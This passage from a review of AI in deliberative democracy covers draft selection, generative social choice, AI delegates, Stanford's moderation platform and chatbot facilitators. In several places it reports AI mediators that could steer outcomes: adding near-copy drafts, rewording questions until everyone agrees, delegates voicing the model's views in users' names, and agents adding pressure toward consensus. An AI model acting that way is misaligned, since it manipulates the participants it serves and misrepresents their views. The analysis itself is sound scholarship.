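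- Only S1 (33%) is better than S2 for the six, which makes 93%. Only S3 is better for the four, which makes 73%. Nobody can block S2, so it wins.

Whoever writes the drafts can change this result. Suppose an AI mediator adds a near-copy of S1. The four now prefer only half of the drafts to both copies, which makes 90% (40% + 50%), so at least one copy survives. The six prefer both copies to S2, which makes 110% (60% + 50%), so they can block S2. A version of S1 wins, though nobody's opinion has changed. Chooi and colleagues recognise that participants must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable, but an organiser would find this hard to check.

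Their method for finding a suitable draft is to generate many, then repeatedly pick a participant at random to strike out the draft they like least, until one remains. With only three drafts, as in the example, the outcome depends heavily on luck. S2 survives 48% of the time, S1 36% and S3 16%. By their formula, a guarantee with a tolerance of ten percentage points and 95% certainty requires about 10,800 drafts. Nobody will read that many, so software would have to predict what people would strike out, and wrong predictions would weaken the protection. Their tests used preferences simulated by ChatGPT.

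### Several statements instead of one

A group can avoid much of this conflict by publishing several statements. With ten people and three statements, each statement should represent about 3.3 people, so any four who share a view should get one. In the example, two statements would represent the six and one would represent the four.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, turned this idea into a formal guarantee for statements that an AI writes. Suppose there are *n* people and *k* statements. The method assigns each person *i* to one statement, *ω(i)*, so that every statement has about *n/k* people. Let *uᵢ(α)* be how well statement *α* captures person *i*'s view. The set of statements is fair if there is no group *S*, statement *α* and score *θ* for which all of these are true:

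1. *S* contains at least *n/k* people.
2. *uᵢ(α)* ≥ *θ* for everyone in *S*.
3. *uᵢ(ω(i))* < *θ* for everyone in *S*.

In other words, if all the members of a group big enough to deserve a statement rate their assigned statements below, say, 5, then there is no statement that all of them would rate 5 or higher. This applies to every possible statement, including those nobody has written yet.

To build the set, the AI looks for a statement that *n/k* people would all rate highly, adds it, sets those people aside and repeats the search with the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that this method meets the guarantee if the AI predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In their tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

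The researchers tried the method on abortion policy in August 2024. One hundred US residents described their views, and the system condensed them into five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for its legality in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

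That is an impressive figure for such a divisive subject, but the careful procedure probably contributed only a little to it. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same responses, the figure was 78. The matching also inflates both figures, because people didn't choose their statements and the researchers paired them only after seeing the ratings.

The guarantee leaves small minorities out by design. Five people in the second sample gave the top rating to a statement in favor of making all abortion a crime, and rated their assigned statements lower. That statement was not in the main set. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to have a claim under the guarantee. In general, a group of *m* people out of *n* has a claim only if there are at least *n/m* statements, so these five would have needed a set of 20.

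It can also overlook an unusual reason for a popular position, such as the paramedic's. Fish and colleagues want each statement to express a whole viewpoint, because rewarding partial agreement with several statements would produce vague, inoffensive ones. This is a sensible protection against false consensus, but it does not ensure that an unusual reason is included if the person who holds it is otherwise content with the majority's statement.

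*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the method by limiting the total number of words and allowing for errors in the AI's predictions. The paper tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Depending on the data, 5% to 19% of the alternative statements checked revealed a group with a justified complaint, compared with 13% to 65% when GPT-4o wrote the set of statements from a single instruction. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings for this comparison, so nobody knows whether the people who wrote the comments would agree.

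Related rules can help with other tasks. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) added a proportionality requirement to the ranking of online comments about campus protests, which improved representation without harming other measures of the conversation's quality. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a fairness rule to each piece of text as a model writes a single statement.

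Fish and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't rely on the AI. Participants vote on one another's statements alongside the AI's, and the organiser adopts the AI's set only if no participant's statement reveals a large enough group with a complaint. This is practical for an assembly of 99 members and returns the decision to them.

### Hard cases

A proportional rule doesn't entitle a minority of one to a statement unless there are as many statements as people. A word limit makes this worse. In Boehmer and colleagues' drug reviews, 80 people shared 160 words, so each was entitled to two words, which is too few to explain an objection.

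The value of a reason doesn't depend on how many people thought of it. If a member who uses a wheelchair points out that the proposed bus stop is at the top of a flight of steps, the other 98 members may change their minds. The facilitator should make sure that everyone hears the objection before the vote. If the others still disagree, the report can say that one member objected and give the reason. If an AI moderator raises an objection that no member holds, the report should say that no member supported it.

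A view that rests on a factual error needs different treatment. Suppose three members oppose a drug treatment programme because they greatly overestimate its cost. The facilitator should point them to the briefing and then ask whether they still object. Some may drop the objection, and others may have another reason they hadn't mentioned. If they still oppose the programme because they don't believe the briefing, the report should give their position, their reason and the official figure. Leaving out their position would falsify the vote, and the report shouldn't replace their reason with a more respectable one they never gave.

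An AI facilitator that checks remarks against a briefing must also distinguish claims the briefing contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. A nurse may know that the local clinic has closed its waiting list even though no official document records it. Treating the nurse's claim as an error would remove the kind of information organisers invite ordinary residents to provide.

Views hostile to other participants are the hardest to handle fairly. If a member of an assembly on housing calls refugees parasites and wants them at the bottom of the waiting list, while two refugees sit at the same table, the facilitator should stop the insult. The facilitator should still record the demand for lower priority, along with the number of supporters and their reasons, because it is a position on the question. Rewriting it as "concerns about fair allocation" would hide what the member wants from the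 people it would hurt. But if the member proposed that the two refugees lose their votes, the chair could rule the proposal out, because members have no authority to expel each other.

Facilitators should be careful about what they treat as hostile. Elstub and Khoban report that some political theorists worry people will see a marginalised group's arguments and way of speaking as unreasonable, especially when these threaten those with more power. A filter that removed every angry remark could silence the people with the strongest grievances.

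Sometimes the majority is hostile to a minority. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that produces 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If people regard the neutral drafts as interchangeable, the Habermas Machine's ranked voting lets a slight majority choose the insulting one. Under the proportional veto, any group larger than 1% of the participants could block that draft, because its members prefer the other 99% of the drafts. Choosing a set of several statements doesn't give this protection, because four people out of ten who share a hostile view have the same claim to a statement as any other four.

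### When dissent gets too much room

Efforts to protect minority views can also overstate their support. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A summary that gives each side one statement of equal length includes everybody, but a reader would probably conclude that the group was evenly split. On a question such as vaccine safety, that impression could do harm. Giving each side equal space also rewards organised groups, since three determined members could make a settled question look controversial by insisting on a paragraph of their own.

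If nine of ten participants agree, Boehmer and colleagues would give their view 90% of the space. This corrects the impression of how much support each view has, but it also makes the space for a view's reasons depend on how many people hold it. Readers need to know both the number and the reasons, and a minority's reasons may take as many words to explain as the majority's. A better rule is to report how many people hold each view and keep their reasons intact.

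To show a position's true weight, a summary should print beside it the number of people who chose it in a private vote. An AI summariser should never use the number of comments instead, because one participant can write fifty. If organisers selected extra members from a small group, they should say so and publish the result with and without adjusting for them. They shouldn't present three members out of 99 as 3% of the public, because the sample is too small to support that estimate.

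A summary preserves a reason if it states it specifically enough for someone who disagrees to answer it. "Some members had concerns about access" is too vague, because readers can't tell what the concerns were. For the high street, the entry might read: "Ninety members supported the closure and nine opposed it. Six opponents expected shops to lose customers who drive. Three said the nearest disabled parking would be too far away. One supporter, a paramedic, expected ambulances to reach the hospital faster, and no other member gave this reason."

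The people whose reasons appear in the entry should check it before publication, for privacy as well as accuracy. If only one paramedic sat in the assembly, for example, readers could identify her by her job, so she should be able to have her job removed from the text while the argument about ambulances stays.

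## Doing the citizens' reasoning for them

A facilitator who treats everyone fairly and records every view can still do too much of the reasoning. Suppose an assembly on bus services is deadlocked, with half the members wanting to keep the late buses and half wanting to spend the money on more buses before school. Overnight the facilitator thinks of a compromise and writes it up with four supporting reasons. The members like it and adopt it the next morning. The council then receives a compromise and four reasons that no resident came up with, presented as the residents' considered view.

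A facilitator does the citizens' reasoning for them when it supplies the arguments, compromises or text that the members met to produce. It can do this without being partial or creating a false consensus, since a compromise it supplies may suit both sides equally and the members may sincerely agree with it.

Helping people take part is different from reasoning for them. An interpreter translates a member's argument, and an official who explains how bus subsidies work gives members something to reason with, but the members still supply the reasons. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that rewrites official documents in plain language for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that 92% to 96% of the sentences in its sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying.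 In one example, its system turned a sentence about life expectancy at birth into one about how long babies born in Scotland could expect to live. It also rounded 76.8 years for males to 77, which shrank the gap between the sexes from 4.2 years to 4, but that small loss of precision is worth accepting because many more people can use the sentence.

Sharoff also suggests that language models could turn personal stories into structured arguments, because public bodies often give more weight to formal reasoning. In the DemocracyNext paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) object to AI that polishes a member's rough input into a reasoned argument, because the member no longer does that work. Whether the AI replaces the member's reasoning depends on what it adds. Suppose a woman says her son waited an hour in the dark for a bus after his shift. The AI could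 restate her point in general terms as "Cutting late buses strands people who finish work at night". But if it adds that the cut would breach the council's equality duties, it has contributed a new argument that she may be unable to defend when someone asks what those duties are. A facilitator can check for this by asking her to explain each reason in the draft in her own words, and can delete any she can't explain.

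### Who writes the recommendations

DemocracyNext says members should always have the final say over the wording of an assembly's recommendations, whoever drafts them. Under FIDE North America's guidelines on citizens' assemblies (2024), members should develop the recommendations, rationales and supporting evidence themselves, in their own words. The Australian foundation newDemocracy (2018), in its handbook for the UN Democracy Fund, also expects a group to give the government the reasoning and facts behind its recommendations.

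If members only approve a draft, having the final say gives them limited protection, because they can strike out a sentence they dislike but may not notice that a point is missing. Their reasons need particular protection, because a minister who wants to adapt a recommendation to new circumstances has to know why members made it. If an AI mediator wrote the reasons after the vote, the minister might rely on arguments that hadn't persuaded any of the members.

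Human assemblies often fall short of this standard. Irish officials draft recommendations for members to revise, and legal experts rewrote the French convention's measures. *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), from CAST, a British research centre on climate and society, concludes that no method simply reflects citizens' underlying wishes, because experts and organisers also shape the recommendations. It is therefore fairer to compare an AI mediator with these assemblies than with an ideal one whose members write every word.

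DemocracyNext also recommends showing drafts to the commissioning authority and interested groups, who can ask what unclear passages mean. AI could ask such questions too, without taking over the writing. It might point out that "a regular service" could mean hourly or daily, and leave the choice to the members.

### Whether a good text makes up for the lost discussion

Part of the value of deliberation comes from giving reasons to other people and hearing theirs. A system that hands citizens finished text removes some of that exchange, and with it some of the value, even if the text is excellent.

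Someone who cares only about good decisions will deny that the members' discussion has any value of its own. On this view, its purpose is to find a good bus policy, so if AI can find an equally good one in a minute, the members no longer need to spend a weekend discussing it.

One answer is that discussion also changes the people who take part. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, emphasises mutual respect, trust and empathy. Chwalisz and colleagues emphasise skills such as listening and weighing evidence, which they compare to muscles that weaken without exercise. They cite a 2026 experiment in which people who used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse after losing access to it. Those tasks differ greatly from discussing bus services with neighbours, so the experiment is weak evidence about deliberation.

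The small number of people in an assembly also weakens the argument from skills. If Ireland held a 99-member assembly every year, it would take about 40,000 years to give each of its roughly four million adults a turn. A government can hardly justify a national assembly mainly by what 99 people learn from it. The argument is stronger for mass deliberation because, as Peixoto (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Hand*, the civic benefits spread as more people take part. But organisers of mass deliberation also have the most reason to let AI do the work for participants.

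Governments convene citizens' assemblies partly to find out what residents think after hearing the evidence and each other. If AI writes a policy and the members approve it, the policy may be well designed, but the government could have asked the AI for it directly. The government learns that the members found the policy acceptable, but not what they would have proposed or why.

Finished text can replace the exchange between members or give them something to discuss, depending on what they do with it. One facilitator told Chwalisz and colleagues that grouping ideas into themes "is the heart of the process", and others said the room lost energy when AI took over. But a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages using AI summaries. At the end of the day, each member received a summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed, which gave everyone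 a shared starting point to discuss and revise. Both accounts are anecdotal, and one of the paper's authors co-founded the company that makes the summary tool. The exchange suffers most when the system replaces contact between members, as in caucus mediation, where each person deals only with the mediator.

Even if the argument is right about the loss, the gain may be larger. Chwalisz and colleagues leave open what to do when a tool produces a measurably better recommendation that participants understand but could not have written themselves. Assemblies already face a similar situation when an expert witness, such as a transport planner, proposes a timetable that no member could have designed. The members question the planner, compare the timetable with alternatives and know whose idea it was. An AI mediator's compromise could be acceptable on the same terms, as one option that is labelled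 as the mediator's and that members scrutinise before they vote.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

Researchers disagree about how well people can reason alone. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that much deliberation happens inside a person's head. He and Simon Niemeyer found that members of citizens' juries changed their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than during formal discussion. Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore argue that people thinking alone mostly look for reasons to support what they already believe, and need opponents to correct them.

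Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether a chatbot could improve this private thinking without supplying the arguments. The experiment included 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one policy by text, such as work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or police use of live facial recognition. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three seven-minute activities beforehand:

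- Some talked with a chatbot based on a proposal by Revel, one of the study's authors, and Pénigaud. It asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. If they asked for facts, it told them to search for themselves.
- Some answered much the same questions in writing, without help.
- The rest watched an unrelated video.

The researchers scored the discussions with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, a standard measure of political debate. It rates each relevant message on seven dimensions: engagement with the conversation, level of justification, content of justification, respect for groups, respect for others' demands, respect for counterarguments, and efforts to build agreement. A message's score is the sum of these ratings, and a group's score is the average of its messages' scores. A message such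 as "I'm against it" scores low. One high-scoring participant accepted that facial recognition has advantages, objected that scanning everyone in public goes too far, and suggested allowing searches with a warrant after a crime.

Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (Cohen's *d* = 0.31) and those that had reflected unaided (*d* = 0.27). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A *d* of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with 50% if the chatbot had made no difference. The gain was modest, but it took only seven minutes. Unaided reflection brought no detectable improvement over the video.

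The benefit appeared in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start (*d* = 0.38 compared with the video). The 88 groups without opposing views showed no benefit, but there were only about 30 of them per activity, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size.

The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the messages, so its scores may have favoured the style of argument it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages. Both checks supported the scoring, but 108 messages are too few to rule out a small bias towards the chatbot groups.

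The experiment shows that a chatbot can help people discuss a policy by asking questions, but not that supplying arguments would have been worse, because no participant used a chatbot that did so. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether people argued better weeks later without the chatbot. This matters because Chwalisz and colleagues count a tool as strengthening an ability only if the ability remains when the tool is gone.

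Talking to other people seems to have provided some of the same benefits as using the chatbot. Before the discussion, chatbot users reported a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons than people in the other two conditions. After it, people in all three conditions had reached similar levels on most survey measures.

### AI delegates and simulated deliberation

The table arranges uses of AI by how much of the reasoning they leave to participants.

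| What the AI does | What participants still do |
|---|---|
| Translates remarks or simplifies a briefing | All the reasoning |
| Asks questions before a discussion | Find and state their own reasons |
| Groups remarks into a first summary | Interpret, correct and develop it |
| Drafts a member's contribution | Supply the starting point and check the text |
| Writes a compromise | Question it, amend it and vote |
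| Deliberates as a user's delegate | Describe their views and correct the delegate |
| Simulates the participants | Nothing |

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates deliberate for their users. A delegate interviews its user, stores what it learns, and then joins discussions on a schedule, without involving the user at the time. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. A ranked-voting rule picks the winner. Users can correct anything their delegate has written, and they get a weekly email with one of its actions to review.

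The delegates' opinions were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. Their average textual similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649, where 1 is the maximum. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But in one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", and 36 people are very unlikely to have chosen the same opening independently. Low and colleagues think the opinions may have expressed the model's own ideas about a topic instead of the user's.

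Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own delegates, only eight had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied with what was submitted, or may never have looked at it.

The winning statements also tended to be vague. The website's method represented the delegates' views better than nine alternatives did, but two AI judges gave its statements average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. When the researchers told a model to write a specific statement, the scores rose to 3.9 and 2.9, but the statement represented the delegates less well. Software made all these judgements, so they don't show whether users would have recognised their own views.

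When members of parliament deliberate for the people who elected them, they hear their opponents, sometimes change their minds, and have to explain themselves to voters. An AI delegate instead works from a record of what its user thought earlier, and the user may never hear the other side. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences through reasons, and that they can't tell whether their website does this. The website's results are closer to those of an ordinary opinion poll than a deliberative one, and organisers should present them that way.

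In simulated deliberation, a language model invents residents and writes their discussion, with no real participants. Some deliberation scholars suggest using such simulations to train facilitators or to give officials a quick first draft in an emergency, alongside real consultation. Trainees can practise on an invented dispute without hurting anyone. But a simulation can't replace an assembly, because nobody can confirm the agreement in private or correct the record. Chwalisz and colleagues recall that testimony from people affected by Ireland's abortion laws was among the most consequential moments of the assembly on abortion. They find it hard to imagine a model's version having the same effect.

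### People who get no deliberation at all

Oleart and Palomo (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object to searching for technical fixes at all. They argue that the search distracts from whether assemblies are desirable, from who owns the AI, and from the parties, trade unions and social movements through which people can act together. They call the Habermas Machine a "deliberation without citizens".

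Some of their evidence comes from the European Union's citizens' panels. In one, organisers gave members virtual-reality headsets but held the online session almost entirely by video call. In another, organisers used an image generator to create faces for imaginary people a policy was meant to help. Several faces showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panels.

The second example is a good warning against using invented people to stand in for absent ones. But much of the critique applies equally to assemblies with human facilitators, and Oleart and Palomo think those cut citizens off from organised politics too. So people who value assemblies can accept the warning without rejecting AI altogether.

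The main reply to this critique is that most people now get no deliberation, so their alternative to an imperfect online discussion may be no discussion. Peixoto observes that selection by lot gives everyone an equal chance of taking part but leaves nearly everyone out. Their exclusion is a good reason to use AI that lets more people talk to each other, for example through translation, but a much weaker reason to use delegates or simulations, which still leave them out. Peixoto also shares some of the critics' concern, because governments often fail to respond to assemblies, and adding participants won't change that unless they can organise to demand a response.

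The people whom assemblies now leave out would also have to want to join. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,850 German adults each read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as the work of AI and the other three as the work of humans. When AI did the task, respondents were less interested in taking part (by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected lower quality (by 0.29 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations).

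These average differences are small, and respondents were judging descriptions rather than systems they had used. They were especially wary of AI that summarised or structured arguments, but rated AI and human fact-checkers similarly. This may be because people mainly want to do the reasoning themselves, but respondents weren't asked for their reasons.

The reluctance came mostly from people who saw few benefits or large risks in AI, while enthusiasts showed little or none. An AI facilitator could therefore change who turns up, and organisers who balance the membership only by age, gender and region wouldn't notice. The problem would be worst at an assembly like Snohomish County's, which had to decide how the county should use AI, because the residents most likely to object might stay away. Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI when people register and set quotas for those attitudes,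 or offer some tables with a human facilitator.

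## AI moderators of live discussion

An AI moderator takes over the part of facilitation that controls who speaks, for how long, and when the group moves to the next subject. The best-documented example is the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a video-meeting website built for deliberative polls. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), the platform's developers, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, report more than 30,000 participants between 2018 and the end of 2025.

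Deliberative polls suit automation better than citizens' assemblies do. Stanford's guidelines for human moderators already ruled out expressing opinions, adding information, correcting false statements and seeking consensus, so the software didn't have to do any of these.

### How a session works

The organiser loads an agenda beforehand, usually three to six proposals with arguments for and against each. As people log in, the software randomly assigns them to rooms of about 8 to 15 people. Latecomers often end up together in the last rooms to fill.

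After some instructions and a round of introductions, a recorded voice presents the first proposal, and the screen shows arguments on both sides. All microphones are off. Anyone who wants to talk clicks a button and gets 45 seconds, or joins a queue that everyone can see if someone else is speaking. When the time is up, the next person's turn begins, and the person who just spoke can rejoin at the back of the queue. Someone with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds while the speaker's clock stops.

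The queue gives everyone the same chance to speak, but not everyone takes it. In a one-hour session, instructions take about 5 minutes and questions for experts take 15, which leaves 40 minutes, or about 53 full turns. Ten equally talkative people would get about five each, but if only three keep requesting turns, they can take almost 18 each without breaking a rule. The developers considered a weighted queue that was slightly fairer, but people in early tests preferred the simple one because they could see how it worked.

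The software prompts people who stay quiet. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a pop-up message, and anyone who hasn't spoken for about three minutes gets a private one. A human moderator would find it hard to prompt a silent member without drawing the whole table's attention to that person. Some messages are simple requests for an opinion, and others quote the argument on the agenda that the group has discussed least.

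Any participant can call a private vote to move on, which passes if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. In a room of 12, two people can therefore end the discussion of a proposal if nobody else answers. If the group never votes to move on, the software moves them on at 120% of the allotted time, or at 100% for the last proposal.

In the final 15 minutes, participants write questions for a panel of experts, rank them, edit the most popular ones and choose two to submit.

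To catch abuse, the software transcribes speech as people talk, scores the transcript for toxicity and checks it against a list of words. If the score is high or someone complains, the software polls the other participants in the room. The result goes to a human supervisor, who can message the speaker, stop them from speaking or remove them. Participants can also report someone for being off-topic, which is riskier because a majority may find an unwelcome argument irrelevant. The supervisor should read the transcript before acting on such a poll.

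Enríquez and colleagues point to Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, as proof that this kind of moderation already works at scale. Stanford's platform used it until 2026, then switched to its own scoring service. The platform's developers don't report how often either service flagged angry remarks that broke no rule.

| Task | What does it |
|---|---|
| Filling rooms, running the queue, timing turns and prompts, counting votes | Fixed rules |
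| Transcribing speech | Speech-recognition software |
| Flagging abuse | An automatic toxicity score, a word list and participants' reports |
| Finding the least-discussed argument | AI that analyses the transcript |
| Combining the rooms' questions for the experts | An algorithm that selects participants' questions, or a language model that writes new ones |
| Silencing or removing someone | A human supervisor |

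The platform therefore keeps order mostly with a timer and a set of rules. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin's research team, calls the platform "AI-assisted" because the group itself makes decisions such as when to move on.

### Comparisons with human moderators

The developers first evaluated the platform by comparing a 2020 deliberative poll on solar power in Tokyo, which had 157 participants, with an earlier face-to-face poll on a similar topic. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) describe the two polls as equal in participants' satisfaction and in how evenly they shared speaking turns. But the polls involved different people, and the second changed the setting as well as the moderator. An advantage of meeting online could therefore have hidden a weakness in the software, or the reverse.

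A Finnish trial in November 2023 tested the effect of meeting online separately from the effect of having no human moderator. The researchers randomly assigned 671 participants to discuss drug policy and fuel taxes in groups of about ten, in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform without one. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* that people learned in all three conditions, and that their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised. The size of the changes differed slightly, but the researchers conclude that the type of meeting didn't affect the outcome.

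This trial is the best evidence that software can replace a human moderator in a deliberative poll without changing what participants end up thinking. It had only a couple of hundred people in each condition, so it could have missed a small difference. Stanford also has a stake in the result. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* lists it as an organiser, along with the Finnish parliament and two Finnish universities.

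Matching human moderators on opinion change is also a fairly easy test to pass, since moderators who keep their views to themselves seem to have little effect on opinions. A poor moderator would more likely affect who talked and whose arguments the others took up.

A trial in Nepal in May 2025 also compared the platform, which 268 people used, with face-to-face discussion. Gelauff and colleagues say the Finnish findings mostly held there, despite more technical difficulties. But according to their list of software changes, participants didn't see the prompts to speak from February 2025 to February 2026, although the platform's logs recorded the prompts as shown. The Nepal trial therefore tested the moderator without one of its main tools.

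The fault affected at least 12 large deployments, with more than 6,000 participants in total. A reviewer who checked the AI facilitator by counting the prompts in these logs would have counted messages that nobody saw. Reviewers should therefore also join a test session and look at what appears on a participant's screen.

### Where organisers have used it

The platform hosted 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants up to December 2025. The table shows some of the main ones. Its last column compares the average time participants spent in the rooms with the scheduled time.

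| Deliberation | Topic | Participants | Average hours spent, out of hours scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, September 2021 | Climate and energy | 1,262 | 3.3 of 5 |
| Meta, 32 countries, December 2022 | Bullying in virtual reality | 7,863 | 2.4 of 5 |
| Meta, four countries, October 2023 | Generative AI | 1,602 | 2.0 of 3.8 |
| Taiwan, March 2024 | AI regulation | 468 | 1.2 of 2 |
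| Meta, five countries, October 2024 | AI agents | 911 | 2.0 of 3 |
| United States, October 2025 | Civil rights and responsibilities | 3,028 | 0.8 of 1.2 |
| India and United States, November 2025 | AI agents | 535 | 1.7 of 2.5 |
| Brazil, December 2025 | AI in public legal aid | 226 | 1.8 of 2.7 |

The average participant in Meta's 2022 forum attended for less than half the scheduled time. People who arrive late, leave early or miss a session don't get their share of the discussion, however fairly the software divides the time among those present.

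America in One Room produced large changes of opinion. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* compares 962 participants with 661 people who only answered the surveys. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many issues, support for climate action among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more.

The comparison group received no briefing, heard no experts and had no discussion, so the study can't show how much the moderator contributed to these changes. It also can't rule out an unintended slant in the briefing materials, which were the same in every room.

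Goyal and colleagues used Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums to study whether people had reconsidered their views or just drifted towards the middle together. They used Kendall's *τ*, which, ignoring ties, is the share of pairs of participants who stay in the same order from before to after, minus the share who swap places. Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If they move to 4, 5 and 6, they are closer together but in the same order, so *τ* is 1. If instead the first person moves to 6 and the others stay where they were, one of the three pairs has swapped, so *τ* is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33.

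On 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, participants changed order more than people who only took the surveys. This suggests discussion did more than pull everyone towards the average. It doesn't show that participants changed their minds for good reasons, and this comparison, too, measures the effect of the whole event, not just the moderator.

### Speaking time and influence

Speaking time is the easiest part of fairness to measure, because the software records every turn. The platform skips some of its prompts at random, so researchers can test whether prompting works. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024) covers 27,899 prompts sent to individual participants between July 2022 and March 2024, and 5,222 that the software skipped. Within 30 seconds, 10.4% of the people who got a prompt asked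 to speak, compared with 6.4% of those whose prompt was skipped.

That is a relative increase of 65%, but only one extra request for every 25 prompts. The first prompt worked best, with about 15% of people responding. By the fourth, prompting people worked no better than not prompting them.

The researchers also had GPT-4, an older language model, rate the statements that followed, to see whether people who spoke after a prompt had less to say. On average, their statements scored about the same as those that followed a skipped prompt, and if anything slightly higher. In a check of only 30 statements, the model's ratings were closer to the human average than a typical single annotator's, but groups of three annotators did better than the model. The ratings covered whether a speaker gave examples, introduced new ideas or built on earlier remarks, among other things, but not whether anyone else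 took up the point.

Goyal and colleagues come closer to measuring influence. They studied 617 participants in 116 groups at a 2021 event on political reform, climate and the economy, and used a language model to classify 6,232 statements. When people in a group voiced more support for a proposal, the group's opinion tended to move further towards it. This link was only slightly weaker among participants who hadn't spoken on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples and anecdotes, but new ideas made no comparable difference.

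Quiet members therefore seem to listen and change their minds. But the study doesn't show whether others change theirs when a quiet member speaks. Novelty by itself also didn't seem to help an argument, which is discouraging for anyone with an unusual reason to offer. These findings are correlations, although the researchers adjusted for where each group started.

Researchers could also use the randomly skipped prompts to check whether groups ended up closer to their quiet members' original views when more of those members' prompts were delivered. They would need data from a great many rooms, because each prompt has only a small effect on who speaks.

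### Chatbots that join the conversation

Other AI moderators join the discussion as named participants and write messages. Much of the research before 2025 used D-agree, a text-based platform with an agent that sorts messages into issues, ideas, and arguments for and against, and posts replies to keep the discussion going. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025) review this work in *From Divergence to Consensus*. Researchers tried the agents in Japan and several Afghan cities, and Hadfi and colleagues studied using them to increase women's participation in online debates in culturally conservative settings. Dong and colleagues later found that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, was better than the earlier kind of agent at helping groups move towards consensus.

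Women's participation matters a great deal where they rarely speak in public debates, but a count of their messages doesn't show whether the men noticed them. A better test would also count replies to women's arguments and check whether those arguments appeared in the final proposal.

Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles built a chat system in which the language model does much more. Participants give their opinions, and the model writes a proposal for them to accept or reject. If anyone rejects it, the model asks why, then chooses one of five strategies for the next attempt:

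- It can explain a point that people have misunderstood.
- It can summarise the discussion.
- It can point out what people already agree on.
- It can suggest a compromise.
- It can reword the question to make it clearer or "more agreeable".

The researchers compared three models from 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT 4.0's proposals scored closest to participants' opinions on a measure of textual similarity and took the fewest rounds to win agreement. Since the researchers compared the models only with each other, the result doesn't show that any of them did better than a human facilitator.

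An AI moderator that rewords the question until everyone agrees is steering the agenda, unless the participants can see the change and refuse it. Scoring a model by how few rounds a discussion takes also rewards it for ending the discussion quickly, while experienced facilitators sometimes slow a group down on purpose. The facilitators whom Beacock and Saltz interviewed liked the idea of live AI summaries for their own use, but warned that showing them to participants, as a chatbot does when it posts a summary in the chat, could bias participants' reactions or steer the outcome.

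A newer experiment could help separate the effects of different kinds of AI assistance. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a trial in Finland in spring 2026 in which about 400 students discussed the use of AI in universities. The trial separately varied whether AI helped students learn about the subject and whether it helped bring their viewpoints together. The planned measures come from surveys and include knowledge, attitudes, trust and views of the discussion's quality.

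### Agents that voice dissent

A language model could also argue for a minority's view, so that a member who disagrees with everyone else has some support. This might affect the group, since Song and colleagues found, according to Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, that several AI agents in a conversation could move people's opinions towards consensus by adding to the social pressure. An agent on the dissenter's side might relieve that pressure, but it would also give that side an extra voice, and the others could reasonably object.

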